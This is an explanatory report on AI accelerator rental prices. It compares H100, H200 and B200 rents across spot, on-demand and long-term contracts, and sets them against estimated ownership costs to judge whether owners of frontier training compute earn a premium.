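# What Cloud Prices for AI Chips Show About Control of Frontier Training Compute

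## How AI chips are owned, rented and priced

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic in AI models, chiefly multiplying very large grids of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google makes a rival line called tensor processing units (TPUs). Many organisations that use accelerators own none and rent them instead from a cloud company, usually by the GPU-hour, or one accelerator for one hour.

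A chip's hourly ownership cost is the total its owner must cover for hardware, financing, loss of value as newer chips arrive, the building, power and staff. The rental premium is the rental price minus this cost, and it has at times been large. Some analysts attribute the premium to ordinary competition among owners who face real risks and a shortage of chips. Others attribute it to the difficulty of leaving a large cloud company, or to Nvidia's power over everyone who buys from it. The dispute matters for AI policy because few firms own enough connected chips to train the most capable models, and some proposals for regulating AI, known as compute governance, would have governments work through those firms.

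The subtraction needs a rental price, and an H100, the Nvidia GPU with the longest public price record, has several on any given day.

### What a cluster is

The H100 and its successor, the B200, usually come in eight-chip servers called nodes. NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, joins the eight chips, and each H100 can move up to 900 gigabytes a second across it. A cluster is a set of nodes in one place, joined by a slower network that commonly carries about 50 gigabytes a second for each chip.

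Training a large model uses both networks. No single chip could finish the job in a useful time, so engineers split it among many chips, which must exchange results after every step before any of them can start the next. Suppose each step takes one second of computing, after which each chip has to send 10 gigabytes. Over the cluster's network, that takes a fifth of a second. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit-per-second line between two cities, it takes eight seconds, so the chip computes for only one second in every nine. With these made-up but plausible numbers, 10,000 scattered chips do the work of about 1,100 chips computing without pause, while 10,000 in one cluster do the work of more than 8,000. Engineers can reduce the delay by having distant groups of chips exchange results less often, but distance still slows training.

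Scattered chips are just as good for plenty of other work. A small experiment fits on one node, and so do many models when used to answer users' questions. Two fleets can therefore offer the same number of GPU-hours but be suited to quite different work. "Frontier training compute" refers only to accelerators connected closely enough to work on one job, in numbers large enough to train the most capable models. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 416 A100s (the generation before the H100) at the French research centre IDRIS, 7,168 at the American national laboratory machine Perlmutter, and 200,000 newer GPUs at Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

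### Who owns the chips

The hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) put the hyperscalers' combined share of the world cloud market at 65%. That figure covers all cloud services, including web hosting. The hyperscalers do not publish a formal split between AI and their other business, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their profit comes from renting out AI chips.

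Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, mainly rent out accelerators. The research firm SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 providers by November 2025, and *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated 84 of them. Large cloud companies can also be customers of neoclouds. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimated that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on GPUs rented through them.

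A marketplace such as Vast.ai lists machines that belong to many owners and lets customers choose among them. Prices can be low, and quality varies widely.

Some AI developers own their chips. Google designs its own and is also a hyperscaler. Meta's data centres rival a hyperscaler's in extent but mostly serve Meta's own products. Carpinelli and colleagues reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic did not own large data centres and bought their computing from cloud companies.

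The last kind of owner, a developer that rents out capacity it does not need, is newer. SpaceX, which trains its own models, has rented chips to Anthropic and Google, two of its direct competitors. Such deals can end quickly. At the end of November 2026, Parekh (2026) described in *AI* how Anthropic was handing chips back and SpaceX was cutting its rents.

### Contracts, from spot to take-or-pay

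Interruptible capacity, usually called spot, commits the customer least, since they can leave at any time. The owner can also take the chips back at short notice for someone who pays more. The owner risks very little because these hours would otherwise earn nothing. Customers can lose a machine halfway through a job, so they save their progress often. This works for batch jobs on a few nodes, but spot is poorly suited to a training run across thousands of chips, which generally halts when one chip becomes unavailable.

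On-demand customers can also leave whenever they like, but the owner cannot evict them. The owner therefore bears the risk of interruption and of machines sitting idle when customers leave, so the hourly rate must cover the hours that nobody rents. An owner with 60% utilisation (the share of available hours for which its chips are rented or working) has to charge two-thirds more per rented hour than an owner with full utilisation to recover the same cost.

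On-demand customers still bear the risk of finding nothing to rent. The price history published alongside SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out in February, March and April 2026, and in September *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that GPU supply had "gone to zero". Two months later, owners faced unsold servers and falling rents, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

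A prepaid block is a fixed number of chips that a customer reserves for fixed dates and pays for in advance. Amazon sells these as Capacity Blocks. The owner takes on the risk of scarcity, because it has to keep the chips free for the start date even if other customers want them. In exchange, the customer pays for the whole block even if its code isn't ready.

A one-year reservation does the same for longer and also fixes the rate, so the owner loses out if market prices rise and the customer overpays if they fall. The customer also pays for any idle hours. In return for that security, owners accept a much lower hourly price. In December 2025, by SemiAnalysis's figures, the middle half of H100 prices ran from $2.20 to $3.00 on demand and from $1.45 to $2.00 on one-year contracts. The one-year figures assume that the customer pays a quarter of the bill up front, so the customer also bears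 some risk that the provider fails.

Multi-year take-or-pay contracts put the most risk on the customer, which must pay whether or not it uses the chips. The owner still gives up any gain from rising prices and bears the risk that the customer cannot pay later in the contract. The customer bears nearly all the other risks, including the risk that newer chips make the contract a poor bargain. Many neoclouds buy their chips with loans backed by these contracts.

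The spread between the short and long ends was very wide in autumn 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity:

| Contract | Length of commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave, short-dated | 3 to 6 months | about $40 million |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 to $50 million (HSBC's estimate) |
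| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million |
| Nscale, average | 5 years | $13.45 million |
| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million |

Commitment doesn't explain all of that, because the contracts were also signed at different times and cover different chips. IREN, a bitcoin miner that became a neocloud, signed with Microsoft in November 2025, when rents were close to their low. CoreWeave's short contracts date from the shortage that followed. As the SpaceX row shows, a deal may run for years on paper but bind the customer for only ninety days, and its price should then be grouped with those of the short contracts.

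### One chip, several prices

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures of the H100's rental price in mid-October 2026. The median list price, based on the on-demand rates providers advertise, was $3.53 an hour for 12 to 18 October. The transaction price, which customers actually paid, was $2.74 an hour on 16 October, according to an index of completed neocloud rentals.

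The transaction index is 22% below the advertised figure, probably partly because of real discounting and partly because the two reflect a different mix of sellers. These two figures aren't enough to separate the effects. The advertised figure was a preliminary median of 36 rates from 34 providers, taken before the week was over, and it counted each rate once however few hours the provider sold. The transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals.

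Hyperscalers post hourly rates on their websites, but discounts exist. Carpinelli and colleagues note that large customers often negotiate contracts with a minimum yearly spend instead. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* estimates what the university's research computing would cost at cloud rates, and acknowledges that anyone buying that much would negotiate a discount or use spot capacity.

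The price of an AI chip depends on the seller as much as on the contract. *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), from the little-known publisher CCIR, sorts providers into three tiers and lists H100 rates of $6.88, $3.29 and $2.57 for 5 May 2026. Customers at the expensive end may be paying for security certification, guaranteed capacity and responsive support. They may also be paying more because switching providers is inconvenient, and a price list can't show which of these reasons explains the higher price.

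The GPU-hour is also a loose measure of what the customer gets. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026, *Agora*) ran eight language models on one eight-GPU node and found that some workloads used up to 45 times as much of a single resource, such as memory bandwidth or traffic between the chips, as others. A flat hourly rate is the same for all of them. Some of the ten providers they surveyed now bill by the second or by the amount of text a model processes.

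### How the indexes are built

Several firms now combine these prices into a single daily or hourly number. Their methods differ at almost every step, starting with what they count as a price.

Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* describes an index made only from completed trades, not advertised offers or surveys. The index covers the spot market, and *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports plans for futures that would track Ornn's live spot prices.

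Silicon Data uses a much wider pool of prices. At its launch in May 2025, Silicon Data (2025) said its H100 index drew on 3.5 million price points from rental platforms around the world, which it adjusts to a standard configuration. The company's product list, on the page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, includes neocloud and hyperscaler versions of the H100 index.

SemiAnalysis publishes two measures of H100 rental prices. Its composite index is an hourly weighted average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, combined with the firm's own surveys of contract prices. Hyperscalers have the largest weight, and the index excludes any price that jumps implausibly far in one step. The other measure covers only one-year contracts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, it is based on surveys of neoclouds and buyers, which the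 firm checks against completed deals, including some that it is helping to arrange. This gives SemiAnalysis a view of prices that few others have, but it also means the firm takes part in the market it measures.

These choices can change the result as much as the market does. From October 2025 to March 2026, the SemiAnalysis composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the middle range of one-year H100 contracts rose nearly 40%, from $1.45–1.95 to $2.00–2.70. The composite did not show the start of the shortage, most likely because of the weight it gives to hyperscalers, whose posted rates seldom change.

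The arithmetic of weighting is easiest to see in CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method that the company's oversight body had not approved, but one that sets out every formula. It uses advertised on-demand prices from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces and leaves hyperscalers out altogether. The index is

$$\text{Index} = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *q* is an advertised price and *w* its weight. Every price starts with a weight of 1. If one provider supplies more than a quarter of all the prices, CF Benchmarks scales that provider down to exactly a quarter and spreads the excess over the others.

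Suppose a marketplace lists 60 machines at $2.00 and four neoclouds list 10 each at $3.00. The plain average is $2.40. The cap cuts the marketplace's weight from 60% to 25%, which raises the index to $2.75 even though no price has changed.

CF Benchmarks also drops any provider whose average price moves by more than 33% from one hourly reading to the next, and readmits it once its price is within 30% of the panel's median. The rule is meant to catch typing errors. In a real shortage, it would also exclude the first provider to raise its prices sharply until the others had raised theirs.

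As expected, Ornn's and Silicon Data's prices differ. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's figures, describes a late May 2026 chart comparing the two H100 series. Silicon Data's had risen steadily and modestly, and the guide called the gap stark. Completed spot trades reflect a supply squeeze at once, while advertised rates change only when someone updates them. The difference is now a practical problem because exchanges have backed both companies, so two traders could hedge the same H100 and settle at different prices. Intercontinental Exchange chose Ornn, while CME, the Chicago futures exchange, planned contracts with Silicon Data, according to *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, August 2026).

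Newer price figures from S&P Global's Platts division, which has long assessed crude oil prices, separate more of the categories. Platts launched 16 daily figures for four Nvidia chips on 1 December 2026. It prices on-demand and interruptible rental separately and quotes each per GPU-hour and per million tokens of model output, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026).

Few of these numbers reflect the largest deals. CF Benchmarks' reference product is a single H100 rented on demand, and Ornn's index tracks spot trades. McDougall and colleagues note that frontier labs negotiate their capacity deal by deal and would not buy more in response to a small cut in the hourly rate. Company filings, where Cape Fear Advisors found the five-year contracts, are better evidence for clusters of tens of thousands of connected chips.

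## How large the gap is between rent and ownership cost

No index tracks ownership cost, so analysts have to estimate it from assumptions about the price of a server, how many years it will earn money and how many hours customers will rent it. Modest changes in those assumptions can turn a large premium of rent over ownership cost into a loss.

The usual method is the user-cost formula, which the American economist Dale Jorgenson developed in the 1960s. It gives the owner's cost for each hour of a machine's time:

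$$c = \frac{P\,(r + \delta) + m}{H}$$

*P* is the purchase price, *r* the yearly interest rate, *δ* the share of its value that the machine loses in a year, *m* the yearly running costs and *H* the number of hours the owner sells. Interest is a cost even if the owner paid cash, because the cash could have earned a return elsewhere. Lost value is also a cost, even though the owner makes no payment for it. If a chip is worth $30,000 at the start of the year and $20,000 at the end, the owner has lost $10,000.

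### What an H100 hour costs its owner

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (Feng and Stiller, 2026), a study of how AI companies bill for hidden model output, lists the inputs to its estimate of cost per GPU-hour. It starts with an eight-GPU server at $285,000 and adds 18% for networking and storage, which brings the capital cost to $336,300.

| Yearly cost | How it arises | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repaying the capital | $336,300 over five years at 9.33% | $87,200 |
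| Operations | 3.5% of the capital | $11,800 |
| Hosting | $150 per kilowatt per month, for 10.2 kilowatts plus a tenth | $20,200 |
| Total | | $119,200 |

Eight chips provide 70,080 GPU-hours a year, so each available GPU-hour costs $1.70. Feng and Stiller's central assumption is 70% utilisation, which raises the cost to $2.43 per GPU-hour used. Their full range of $1.90 to $3.40 comes entirely from varying utilisation between 90% and 50%.

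The annual repayment corresponds to *P*(*r* + *δ*) in the formula and equals 25.9% of the capital. In the first year, 9.3 percentage points of that are interest and 16.6 are lost value. In later years the interest shrinks and the lost value grows by the same amount, so the total stays level.

These figures leave out electricity, which Feng and Stiller count separately at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A server at full load would add about 21 cents per GPU-hour. Including electricity, the cost is $1.91 for a chip rented all year, which is the right comparison for a one-year contract, and $2.64 for a chip rented 70% of the time, which is closer to on-demand rental.

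Feng and Stiller don't name the chip in their $285,000 server. Their experiments ran on H100s and H200s, and the 10.2 kilowatts they assume is the maximum draw of Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server, so their cost estimate describes that generation and is too low for a B200 server.

### How far the answer moves

Useful life and utilisation matter most. With everything else as Feng and Stiller have it, and electricity included, the cost per rented GPU-hour comes out as follows:

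| Years until the chip is worth nothing | Rented all year | Rented 70% of the time | Rented half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $2.57 | $3.59 | $4.94 |
| 5 | $1.91 | $2.64 | $3.61 |
| 6 | $1.75 | $2.41 | $3.28 |
| 8 | $1.54 | $2.12 | $2.88 |

The interest rate matters less. With a five-year life and no idle hours, raising it from 6% to 15% increases the cost only from $1.81 to $2.10.

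People therefore disagree about how long a chip earns money. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that sceptics say three years, companies assume six in their accounts, and the hardware itself lasts seven to nine. The physical lifespan looks fairly settled. Google switched off its last P100s, a chip from the 2010s, in September 2026. At Delta, an American academic cluster, operators replaced only six of 1,056 cards over the periods Zeoli cites, or under 1% a year.

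An old chip may still run well but earn very little, because newer chips do more work per dollar. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's lenders settled on six years of straight-line depreciation, an equal write-down each year, with no resale value at the end. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* is more optimistic, arguing that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keeps older chips useful for longer than the accounting convention assumes.

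The worked example also assumes level repayment, which understates the first-year cost if the server loses value faster early on. If the H100 server lost 35% of its value in its first year instead of 16.6%, that year's cost, with electricity and no idle hours, would be $2.79 per GPU-hour instead of $1.91. An owner who expects rents to collapse needs to recover more of the server's price early, so a high first-year rent may not include a premium over cost.

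In a shortage, the problem is reversed. If chips hold their value for a year, *δ* is zero and the same calculation gives only $1.11. But the chip's resale price would probably have risen too, and an economist would then use that higher price for *P*. Applied consistently, this method makes the premium disappear by definition, because buyers of used chips will pay more for whatever extra rent they expect to collect. Finding a premium therefore requires comparing rents with the price of new servers, which already includes Nvidia's profit. The comparisons below do that, assuming a five-year life.

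### The H100 from 2023 to 2026

SemiAnalysis has published H100 rents going back to 2023. The table compares the midpoint of each rent range with the matching ownership cost.

| Period | One-year contract | Against $1.91 | On demand | Against $2.64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | +60% | no figure | |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | +23% | $3.90 | +48% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | +5% | $3.00 | +14% |
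| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | +2% | $2.75 | +4% |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | −11% | $2.60 | −2% |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | +23% | sold out | |

The calculation probably overstates the early premium because it assumes a server price of $285,000 throughout. SemiAnalysis says server makers raised their margins sharply during the shortage of 2023 and 2024, so early buyers likely paid more.

By October 2025, an owner signing a one-year contract at the midpoint collected about 20 cents an hour less than the chip cost to own. Owners still had good reason to rent, because they had already bought the servers and would earn nothing by leaving them idle. The servers were also hard to sell. According to Cape Fear Advisors, loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale stop the borrowers from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Once the chips are in place, rent can fall far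 below ownership cost before owners would save money by switching them off.

Then demand exceeded supply, and one-year prices recovered. SemiAnalysis heard of customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, in some cases for another four years. Very few people had expected this of a chip launched in 2022.

Comparing rent with ownership cost at a single date can mislead, because a chip earns rent for years. An owner who bought in mid-2023 and signed a new one-year contract each summer at SemiAnalysis's midpoint would have earned about $2.98, $2.30 and $1.85. The average, $2.38, is roughly 25% above the $1.91 ownership cost, even though the third contract lost money. That owner did well mostly because of the luck of buying early. Someone who bought in late 2024 would have had thin margins from the start.

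For autumn 2026 the evidence comes from spot-type indexes. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported Ornn's H100 rent at $2.69 in early August and $3.28 on 7 September. The mid-October index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74. At 70% utilisation, those rents are 2%, 24% and 4% above ownership cost. If the chips were rented nearly all the time, which is more likely in a shortage, the rents would be 40% to 70% above it. Utilisation and rent tend to rise together, so the actual premium over ownership cost varies more than rent does.

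Measured on Silicon Data's gentler H100 series, the premium would have grown more slowly over the spring.

### What the hyperscalers list

Amazon's prepaid blocks are the easiest hyperscaler product to follow over time. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* includes an example bill from March 2025 that lists an H100 in Ohio at $3.93 an hour. By summer 2026 the same chip cost $5.19 there. The H200 rose from $4.33 to $4.98 at the start of 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. It reached $5.97 in July after a second increase of about 20%, which Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) lists chip by chip.

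Amazon attributes these changes to supply and demand. A year earlier, it had instead cut on-demand H100 prices by up to 45%, and AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) described the cut as a way of passing on cost savings. But the cost of owning chips already in a data centre doesn't fall by 45% in one month, so both changes look like responses to the market.

Google has no single list price for an H100. CloudOptimo's *a3 highgpu 4g vs a3 highgpu 8g* gives an on-demand rate for an eight-H100 machine that works out to about $11 per GPU-hour. Google Cloud's *Dynamic Workload Scheduler pricing* lists an H100 at $5.20 per hour if the customer reserves dates in advance and $4.79 under flex-start, where the job waits until Google has room. The on-demand price is more than double the flex-start price.

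Amazon offers similar discounts to customers who commit. In March 2026 Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* listed a B200 at $14.24 on demand, $11.22 with a one-year commitment, and $6.15 with a three-year commitment to that machine type. In May the B300, a later version of the B200, cost $17.80 on demand and $7.69 with the longest commitment, according to Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price*.

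Amazon's prepaid H100 rents for about twice the $2.64 ownership cost, and Google's on-demand H100 for about four times. Feng and Stiller's estimate may not fit a hyperscaler very well. Amazon borrows at lower rates than a young neocloud and buys in enormous volume, which lowers its cost, but it also provides security, support and many connected services, which raise it. These extras probably don't account for the gap of about $8 an hour between Google's on-demand price and the ownership cost, and few large customers pay that price anyway.

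Neocloud list prices rose too. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that Nebius announced its second price rise in three months, effective 1 October 2026. 赵's *GPU云服务掀涨价潮* reproduces a screenshot circulated on X that shows the new rates: $4.50 for the H100, $5.40 for the H200, $8.50 for the B200 and $9.50 for the B300. It also relays an investor's account of an auction in which Nebius's customers bid 15 to 20% above its previous top price for the newest chips.

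### The newer chips

The H100 calculation doesn't carry over directly to the B200, which costs more and draws more power. Nvidia doesn't publish a price list, and buyers negotiate prices for whole systems rather than single chips. A system can cost much more than the chips inside it. According to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, Nvidia's first eight-chip AI server cost about $129,000 in 2016, when the eight chips alone would have cost about $48,000.

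One way around the missing server price is to calculate the highest price that each rent could have covered. Under Feng and Stiller's financing terms, each extra $100,000 in the price of an eight-chip server adds about 50 cents to the cost of each available GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300s, the rack-mounted version of the B300, or about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. That is probably a little high for a B200, so using it would overstate the cost of ownership and understate any rental premium.

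| Date (2026) | B200 rent | Server price it covers, rented all year | Server price it covers, rented 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early March | $2.31 | $320,000 | $190,000 |
| Late April | $4.95 | $850,000 | $570,000 |
| 7 September | $6.75 | $1.21 million | $820,000 |
| 20 October | $8.77 | $1.62 million | $1.11 million |
| 28 November | $9.52 | $1.77 million | $1.21 million |

The first four rents are Ornn's. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reported the two from spring, 정 reported the September one, and Tunguz reported the October one in *How Large is the AI Circle?*. The last rent comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index, so the figure may not continue the same series.

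In early March, the average B200 rent of $2.31 an hour would barely have paid for a server at the H100's price, let alone a newer one. That average is somewhat suspect. SemiAnalysis reports that early in 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible B200s, and it is hard to believe that prices in two markets differed by a factor of six. Tunguz notes that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers more than doubled between September 2025 and April 2026, so part of the explanation may be that a single average described the market poorly.

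By late November, the rent could have paid for a $1.2 million server even if it sat idle 30% of the time. Any plausible price for a B200 server is far lower, so the autumn premium was large whatever the exact price.

Assuming an eight-chip B200 server costs $500,000, ownership costs $3.22 per chip per hour if the chip is rented all year and $4.47 at 70% utilisation. An H200 server uses as much power as an H100 server but has more memory. Assuming it costs $335,000, ownership costs $2.99 per chip per hour at 70% utilisation.

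Higher hardware prices explain little of the rise in rents. Novaknown's *Nvidia Told Major Customers AI Systems Will Cost 15% More* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027. On a $500,000 server, a 15% increase adds about 37 cents per available hour, while Ornn's B200 price rose by more than $6 between March and October.

### Comparisons that leave costs out

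Some published comparisons find a far larger gap because they count fewer costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of an A800, Nvidia's version of the A100 for the Chinese market, at $0.79 an hour, compared with cloud prices of $2.82 to $5.64 for similar chips. That figure covers three years of depreciation, power and maintenance on the card alone. It assumes the card is never idle, and it leaves out interest, the server around the card, networking and staff, as the paper acknowledges. Interest at Feng and Stiller's rate would add about 12 cents, and the server and network would add much more. Cloud prices for that generation have also fallen since. Soterra Labs' *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists an A100 at Amazon for $2.74 an hour on demand and $1.48 prepaid.

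The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) compared Ornn's rents with six-year straight-line depreciation and found that the rents were 9% to 143% higher. This is evidence that chips were holding their value better than companies assume in their accounts, but it is weak evidence of a rental premium, because depreciation is only one part of ownership cost. For Feng and Stiller's server, six-year depreciation is $0.80 per available hour out of a full cost of $1.75, so an owner charging twice the depreciation would still lose money.

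The firm also has a financial interest in the answer. a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* announces its investment in Ornn, the company that supplied the data. It also describes Ornn's plans to sell chip owners protection against a fall in their chips' value, with the pitch that straight-line depreciation schedules are crude. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Ornn's index draws on completed trades.

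### Where the premium was large, small or absent

The next table compares three kinds of short-term price from the second half of 2026 with ownership cost at 70% utilisation. The premium is in brackets.

| Chip | Ownership cost | Index reading, 28 November | Nebius list price, from 1 October | Amazon prepaid block, from 1 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | $2.64 | $2.95 (+12%) | $4.50 (+70%) | $5.19 (+97%) |
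| H200 | $2.99 | $6.88 (+130%) | $5.40 (+81%) | $5.97 (+100%) |
| B200 | $4.47 | $9.52 (+113%) | $8.50 (+90%) | $12.36 (+176%) |

The H200 is the exception in the table. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it costs roughly the same to own. An H100 rented for about 70% of the H200's price in early September and 43% in late November. Something other than ownership cost was pushing up the H200's rent, and it had little effect on the H100's.

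The early five-year contracts, by contrast, seem to carry little premium over the cost of ownership. Filings collected by Cape Fear Advisors give revenue per megawatt, which SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.1 kilowatts per chip converts into a rough hourly rate. IREN's five-year deal with Microsoft comes to about $2.30 per GPU-hour and Nscale's five-year average to about $3.20, while owning a newer chip costs $3.22 per hour with no idle time. These rates are loose, because a site that needed a quarter more power per chip would have earned a quarter more per hour. IREN's later three-year contracts convert to at least $4.75, and CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months convert to about $9.50, almost exactly the late-November B200 reading.

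SemiAnalysis reaches a similar view of the long deals by a different method. It estimates that most four- and five-year contracts earn the neocloud an annual percentage return in the teens. In the H100 calculation, raising the return from 9.33% to 15% adds 19 cents an hour, or about 10%, which is a decent profit but far less than the doubling in the short-term market.

An owner may not collect the full contract rate, even when that rate is high. Tunguz uses SpaceX's filings to derive a negotiated price of $5.27 per chip-hour and realised revenue of only $2.44, both from before the rent cuts of late November. The revenue figure would be low if SpaceX was still delivering chips, so it may reflect timing more than profit.

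Rents were therefore far above ownership cost for some contracts at some times. Neocloud H100 rents were far above cost in 2023, but the premium shrank through 2024 and was gone by October 2025. A moderate premium returned in 2026. By autumn 2026, short-term rents for H200s and B200s were at least double the ownership cost. Hyperscaler list prices for the H100 were well above cost in both 2025 and 2026, though many of the hyperscalers' biggest customers pay less. The five-year contracts signed near the bottom of the market, which are the ones that cover tens of thousands of connected chips, had little or no premium.

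## The view that high rents are what a competitive market charges

Ordinary competition can make a premium disappear and return even when no owner has market power, the ability to keep prices above cost without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Part of the premium appears because the usual cost estimates are too low, since they leave out risks that no owner would take for free. The rest is scarcity rent, the income above cost that owners earn while supply cannot yet expand.

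### The price of risk

The H100 estimate of $2.64 an hour treats the chip's useful life, its utilisation and the cost of money as known, and assumes that every customer pays. The owner knows none of this when it buys the server.

Nvidia now sells something close to insurance against these risks, and the terms give a rough price for bearing them. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes a six-year agreement in which Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at agreed rates if the neocloud can't find enough customers. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any revenue above those rates. In the paper's example, a neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour in the first year, when Nvidia's guaranteed rate is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, which leaves the neocloud $5.52.

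Nvidia's share comes to about 18% of revenue over the six years, and the neocloud's modelled return falls from 40.7% a year to 25.4%. If the neocloud has to use the guarantee, it earns nothing or loses a little. An owner that gives up 15 percentage points of annual return for this protection either thinks there is a real risk of needing it or has lenders who do. But few other companies sell such guarantees, so Nvidia's fee may be higher than the risk alone would justify.

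Lenders also charge for the risk that a borrower's customers won't pay. The venture capital firm Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) compares several loans to CoreWeave, all for broadly the same hardware. CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate when its customer is a hyperscaler, and 4.5 to 5.5 points over when its customers are less creditworthy. Lenders quote 8 to 9 points over the benchmark to a small neocloud with no highly rated customer.

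If the owner fails too, its lenders may end up running the cluster. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to Musk's company xAI whose lenders may take over the Colossus cluster and rent it out until they are repaid. They would need engineers who know the machine, because by McNulty's figure about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year. Delta's operators replaced under 1% of their cards a year, but the 9% figure comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run and probably includes many faults that didn't require a new card.

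These loan terms change the break-even rent, the lowest rent at which an owner recovers its costs. In the table below, the owner of an H100 server expects a 20% annual return on its own money, borrows the rest of the purchase price and rents out the chips 70% of the time. The 12% rate is roughly what a small neocloud's quote comes to.

| Loan | Average cost of money | Break-even rent if the chip earns for 5 years | Break-even rent if it earns for 3 years |
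| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% of the price at 5.9%, with a hyperscaler as customer | 9.4% | $2.64 | $3.59 |
| 75% of the price at 12%, with no highly rated customer | 14% | $2.86 | $3.81 |
| 50% of the price at 12% | 16% | $2.96 | $3.91 |

Taking two years off the chip's life adds 95 cents an hour, while going from the best loan to the worst adds only 32.

Lenders' repayment rules raise the rent an owner needs in the early years by more than that. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that lenders typically want full repayment within three to five years. Nishball and colleagues report that banks also want a project's cash to cover each repayment at least 1.3 times over. To meet that test on a loan for 75% of the price, a fully rented H100 server has to earn $1.77 per GPU-hour if the loan runs for five years at 5.9% interest, or $2.61 if it runs for three years at 12%. An owner with the three-year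 loan recovers some of the extra 84 cents later, when the chip is free of debt, but still can't accept $2 per GPU-hour.

Risk and financing can therefore explain the whole H100 premium at the neoclouds' transaction prices, which averaged $2.95 an hour in late November 2026 by one index. They can't explain the whole premium on newer chips. For a $500,000 B200 server, a three-year life and the worst loan in the table give a break-even rent of about $6.70 an hour. On those pessimistic assumptions, Ornn's B200 rent of $6.75 on 7 September could have been a competitive price, but the rent had risen to $9.52 by late November.

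### The dispute over how long chips last

How long a chip stays useful is disputed. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who predicted the American housing collapse of 2008, accused the big technology companies of spreading the cost of their chips over too many years, a practice he called "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" (Fortune, 2025). He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

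Depreciation is the part of an asset's price that a company counts as an expense each year. If a company buys $60 billion of servers, it reports an expense of $10 billion a year on a six-year schedule and $20 billion a year on a three-year schedule. The cash it spends is the same, but the longer schedule makes reported profit $10 billion higher in each of the first three years. If the servers turn out to be worthless after that, a company on the six-year schedule has to write off the remaining $30 billion at once.

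Companies disagree about how many years to depreciate their hardware over. According to Constellation Research's *AI infrastructure spending is upending enterprise financial modeling*, Alphabet uses six years, Meta uses 5.5 for some equipment, and Amazon cut the figure for some of its servers from six years to five. Amazon's finance chief, quoted in the newsletter ARPU, attributed the cut to the faster pace of AI development and put the reduction in that year's operating income at about $700 million. The chief executive of Scaleway, a European neocloud, told ARPU's source that his company assumes three years. Wing notes that CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four for identical hardware.

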